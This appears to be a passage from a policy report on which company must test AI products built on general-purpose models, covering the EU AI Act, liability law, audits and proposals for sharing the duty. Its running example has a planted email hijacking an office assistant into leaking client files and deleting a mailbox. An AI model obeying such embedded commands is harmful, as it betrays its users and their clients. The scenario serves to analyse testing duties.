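For example, the maker of a brake sensor might assume that the car will read its signal every ten milliseconds. If the car reads it only every fifty, the sensor can pass all its own tests and the brakes can still respond too late. For the office assistant, the model provider might assume that a person will approve every message with client data. The builder would have to confirm this for each configuration it sells, and would find that it isn't true for customers who turn approval off.

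The comparison with cars has limits. A sensor does a narrow job, so its maker can list most of the conditions that matter. A general-purpose model can do so many things that no list of assumptions will be complete, and a few words of instruction can change its behaviour. The method would still show builders which conditions the provider had in mind, which many of them don't know now.

Aviation puts more weight on independent checks. In their review of AI audits, Davis and colleagues take three conditions from aerospace practice:

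- The auditors are independent and come from outside the company.
- They follow a systematic, traceable process based on a standard or certification scheme.
- They test at the level where the fault could occur, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

Mandatory audits don't prevent every failure in aviation, though crashes are rare. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues identify two integration failures as primary causes. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software and put it into use without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. The pilots were as much a part of the system as the software. A test of the office assistant should similarly include the partner who clicks to approve a message, because she may not understand what she is approving.

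There is much less practice of this kind to draw on in AI. Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024, added papers from their own collection, and screened 4,259 documents. Only 58 covered AI audits that examined integration, and 38 of those (65.5%) conceptualised or proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing method. The review may have missed audits by companies and community groups because its search focused on academic work, and it predates most research on today's agents.

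Most of the 58 documents also did not meet the aerospace conditions. More than half did not clearly identify an auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues consider the third condition met, because they had selected only audits that covered more than the model. That seems generous, since they also found documents in which model measurements were presented as results for a whole system. One study was described as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only how well the models classified images.

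Access was a recurring obstacle. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter involved outside vendors, even though integration often crosses company boundaries. Model providers and the companies using their models rarely worked together to trace a problem along the whole chain. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets don't make this lack of access unavoidable. They point to medical devices, where manufacturers also have trade secrets but an international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems under review.

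## Does any law make someone test the combined product?

Few laws make a specific company responsible for testing a combined product before release. The European Union's AI Act does so for certain high-risk uses, which don't include an ordinary office assistant, and lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027. Liability law can make a company pay after a failure, which gives it a reason to test but doesn't require it to.

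### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets different duties for a model and for a product built on it. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can integrate into other systems. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes itself. The Act calls any company that sells an AI system under its own name a "provider". Under the Act, the firm behind the office assistant is therefore the provider of an AI system, and the accountancy practice is the deployer.

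A model provider's duties are mostly about information. Under *Article 53*, it must document how it tested the model and what it found, and give builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate it and try to make it misbehave. The duties for these models apply whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product, according to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage. In both cases, the provider has to evaluate the model rather than the combined product.

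Builders who believe a model provider has broken the rules can report it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Builders rarely take on the model provider's duties themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even a company that modifies a model takes them on only in exceptional cases. The office assistant's builder has only added instructions, tools and a scaffold.

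*Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to test the whole system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For an integrated product, the provider is usually the application builder. The builder must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other systems. A builder who tested a hiring agent without its mail connector would therefore struggle to defend the test.

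The Act lets the builder choose the threshold, as long as it suits the system's purpose. Showing that a system meets a stricter threshold takes many more test runs without a failure, so the builder has a reason to choose a loose one. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the builder also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

| What the company supplies | Who has the duty | What it must test | When the duty applies |
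|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Model provider | No particular test, but it must document its testing | Since August 2025 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | The model | Since August 2025 |
| AI system for a listed high-risk use | Usually the application builder | The whole system | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI system that is high-risk under product safety law | Usually the product's manufacturer | The whole system | From 2 August 2028 |
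| Any other AI system | Nobody | Nothing under these rules | No date |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified an exemption for older products. A builder who lawfully sells a hiring agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The passage explaining this exemption gives no rule for new model versions. If replacing the model doesn't count as a significant design change, some builders could replace it several times without anyone having to test the resulting product.

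### The office assistant under the AI Act

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and separately covers AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that reads and sends an accountancy practice's mail is in neither group, however much damage it could do. The European Commission (2025) writes that systems outside the regulated categories can be sold and used without any requirements. When it proposed the Act, it estimated these would make up 85% of all AI systems. That estimate predates today's agents, so the current share may differ.

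The position changes if the practice starts using the assistant to rank job applicants. The Act exempts some listed uses, such as preparatory tasks, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Ranking applicants from their personal data would almost certainly count as profiling. Under *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. Once the duties apply, the practice itself would probably have to test the assistant, although it has never seen the scaffold.

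The builder would then have to give documentation to the practice, explain known failure modes and provide access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the builder's terms could therefore leave the practice required to test without any right to the builder's help.

The builder's advertising matters too. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, draft European Commission guidelines require a provider to describe the intended purpose consistently in all its materials. A builder whose advertisements showed the assistant sorting CVs probably could not rely on a clause in its terms excluding hiring.

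If the builder had sold the assistant for hiring from the start, it would have the duty to test. It would also need written agreements with its suppliers, including the model provider, about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from these agreements. If the builder used a free mail connector, the connector's developer wouldn't have to give it any information, but the builder would still have to test the combination. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a European think tank, cautions that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

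Supervision is divided similarly. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. If a builder uses another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority generally supervises the product. A failure caused by the combination could require both authorities to investigate.

### Other European duties to test

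Data protection law comes closer to covering the ordinary office assistant. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing the security of their data processing. The requirement applies to both the practice, which decides how to use its clients' data, and the builder, which processes that data on the practice's behalf. But the regulation leaves them to judge what is appropriate and doesn't require either to test the complete assistant before release, so each could again assume that the other has tested it.

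From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to test their products' security regularly. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, point out that a manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the components it integrates, including free ones, and cannot shift responsibility for the assembled product entirely to its suppliers. The act would probably cover an office assistant that the practice installs on its computers, but it might not cover one the practice uses only through a browser. If the act covers the assistant, the builder would have a fairly clear duty to test how it handles emails with planted commands. The act covers only security, so it wouldn't require tests for ordinary mistakes, such as sending a payment reminder to the wrong client.

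The EU added a narrower rule to the AI Act in July 2026, prohibiting systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A builder could hardly demonstrate this without testing the finished product.

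### Who pays for harm in the EU?

The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't require anyone to test a product, but it gives manufacturers a reason to. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, so testing that prevents harm also reduces its liability. The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

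Suppose a planted email makes the office assistant forward client files to a stranger, then delete the partner's whole mailbox, including her private family photographs. The partner could claim compensation for the lost photographs from the builder, as the assistant's manufacturer. She could also claim from the model provider, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. If both companies were liable, she could recover the full amount from either.

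The provider would have a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design rather than from the model. It could argue, for example, that the builder should never have let the assistant delete mail without approval. The builder has no similar defence, because it designed the assistant.

The leaked files are worth more than the photographs, but the directive provides little compensation for the leak. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used professionally. A loss of privacy or a purely financial loss does not create liability either. The practice would have to rely mainly on its contract with the builder, and its clients would have to rely mainly on data protection law. The directive therefore gives the builder only a weak reason to test for leaks, though it gives the maker of a talking toy a stronger reason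 to test for anything that could injure a child.

Test records could still matter in a lawsuit. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But a builder can't escape liability just by showing that it tested carefully.

Someone who changes the product later may also become liable. Riegler and colleagues note that the directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A consultant who added a send tool to the assistant and sold the result could count as a manufacturer.

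### The US rule on component parts

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that is influential but not binding. Under its rule on component parts, a supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
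- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A claimant could argue that a model is defective if it obeys a command in a stranger's email. The provider could answer that no model resists every such attack, that it warned builders about the danger, and that the same model can't leak anything in a product that doesn't send mail. To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the claimant generally must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A competing model with much better test results could help show this.

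Whether the provider participated in the integration depends on what its staff did. Offering an API with standard documentation or giving ordinary technical advice would probably not count as participation. It could count if the provider's engineers had helped decide how the assistant reads and sends mail.

The rule is reasonable for ordinary components, because nobody expects a screw manufacturer to study every machine that uses its screws. It fits less well when every component works as intended and the harm comes from the combination. In that case, a provider that supplied a sound model and stayed out of the design would not be liable under either part of the rule. The rule also gives a cautious provider a reason to avoid getting involved, because helping a builder redesign the assistant after a failed test could make the product safer but increase the provider's legal risk.

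The builder can't use this rule to avoid liability, because it sells the finished product. But US courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product, and product liability usually covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. As in Europe, the practice would probably have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of the leak.

### Voluntary schemes in Singapore and the United States

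Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched by IMDA in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its testing advice covers the agent as a whole, so an organisation that followed it would test the whole system. But the framework is voluntary, so the office assistant's builder could ignore it without breaking any law.

Binding duties are also rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required a model developer to evaluate its model. The binding duties that did exist mostly applied to companies that use or distribute AI, so a builder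 or deployer could still have to test a product under the rules for its industry.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. It concerns AI in general, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

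These commitments apply to the six companies, not to the many others that build on their models. An auditor might look at how a provider checks its business customers, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the audits will cover integrated products. Even a thorough audit of the office assistant's model provider could be completed without anyone using the assistant.

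### Who should have the duty to test?

Goemans and colleagues would focus on builders whose systems, such as coding agents, make a model significantly more capable. They argue that these builders are best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. They think it may be neither feasible nor useful to make the builder of a language-learning app follow a leading AI company's safety practices.

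Goemans and colleagues concede that those builders would be hard to find among so many. Their approach would also miss products that are dangerous without being unusually capable, such as the office assistant. They would leave such products to existing laws, which seldom require a test of the whole system.

Riegler and colleagues would give the duty to whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. Their evidence is an experiment with a small, 1.2-billion-parameter model. The model found all nine security flaws that the researchers had planted in a program when it ran inside a full pipeline with hand-written search patterns and test inputs. Without those additions, it triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. Nearly all the capability came from the people who assembled the pipeline. The researchers accept that this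 is a single case and that they had repeatedly adjusted the pipeline to find these nine flaws.

Their proposal covers people who measure offensive capabilities or rely on the results, so it is narrower than a duty to test every product. In the office assistant example, the same principle would apply mainly to the builder, who chose the tools and can foresee an email from a stranger. But the practice can switch off approval and the provider can replace the model, so each company could argue that someone else controlled the part that mattered.

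The software industry group BSA wants each company's duties to depend on its role. Its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, deployers and "integrators", BSA's name for application builders. A company can carry out a duty only if it has the necessary information. BSA points out that privacy law already divides duties between organisations that decide how to use data and those that process it for them.

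But BSA describes what each company knows without saying who should test the combination. It considers deployers best placed to review outputs and assess the system's performance in real conditions. For the office assistant, this could mean the practice discovers problems after it starts using the product. BSA also compares a model to an engine and an AI system to a car. By that comparison, the integrator should test the finished product, as a carmaker would, and a law based on roles could require it to.

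After its toy tests, PIRG criticized OpenAI and other model providers, and its position would put more responsibility on them. These companies are few, have more money and expertise than most builders, and can cut off an unsafe product. Kumma, for example, behaved better within weeks after OpenAI suspended its maker, and no regulator had acted that quickly.

A provider can't realistically test every product built on its models, though. It also sees only what passes through its own service, so it might never learn that the office assistant had emptied a mailbox. A more practical duty would be to ask customers what they are building and require test results for the riskiest products, such as children's toys and agents that act without approval. Some small builders might then struggle to get access to a model.

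*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests sharing responsibility because no company has all the information. The regulated company that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulation would also cover its suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For the office assistant, however, this would leave the main responsibility with a customer that is poorly equipped to test the product.

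These proposals would be easier to combine if the law separated running the test from helping the tester. The builder could run the system-level test before release. The law could require the model provider to disclose known failures and give the builder technical access, as the AI Act already does in some high-risk cases. Customers could keep to the settings the builder had tested, or arrange another test if they wanted different ones. Giving the provider its own duty would also make it harder for the provider to leave all the safety work to the builder, which is the danger of a weak rule that covers only one company.

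The main objection to such a requirement would be the burden on small builders, especially in staff time. A legislator could reduce it by requiring a full test only for products that can act without approval or reach sensitive data, but would then have to decide whether an assistant that only drafts replies to an accountant's clients needs one.
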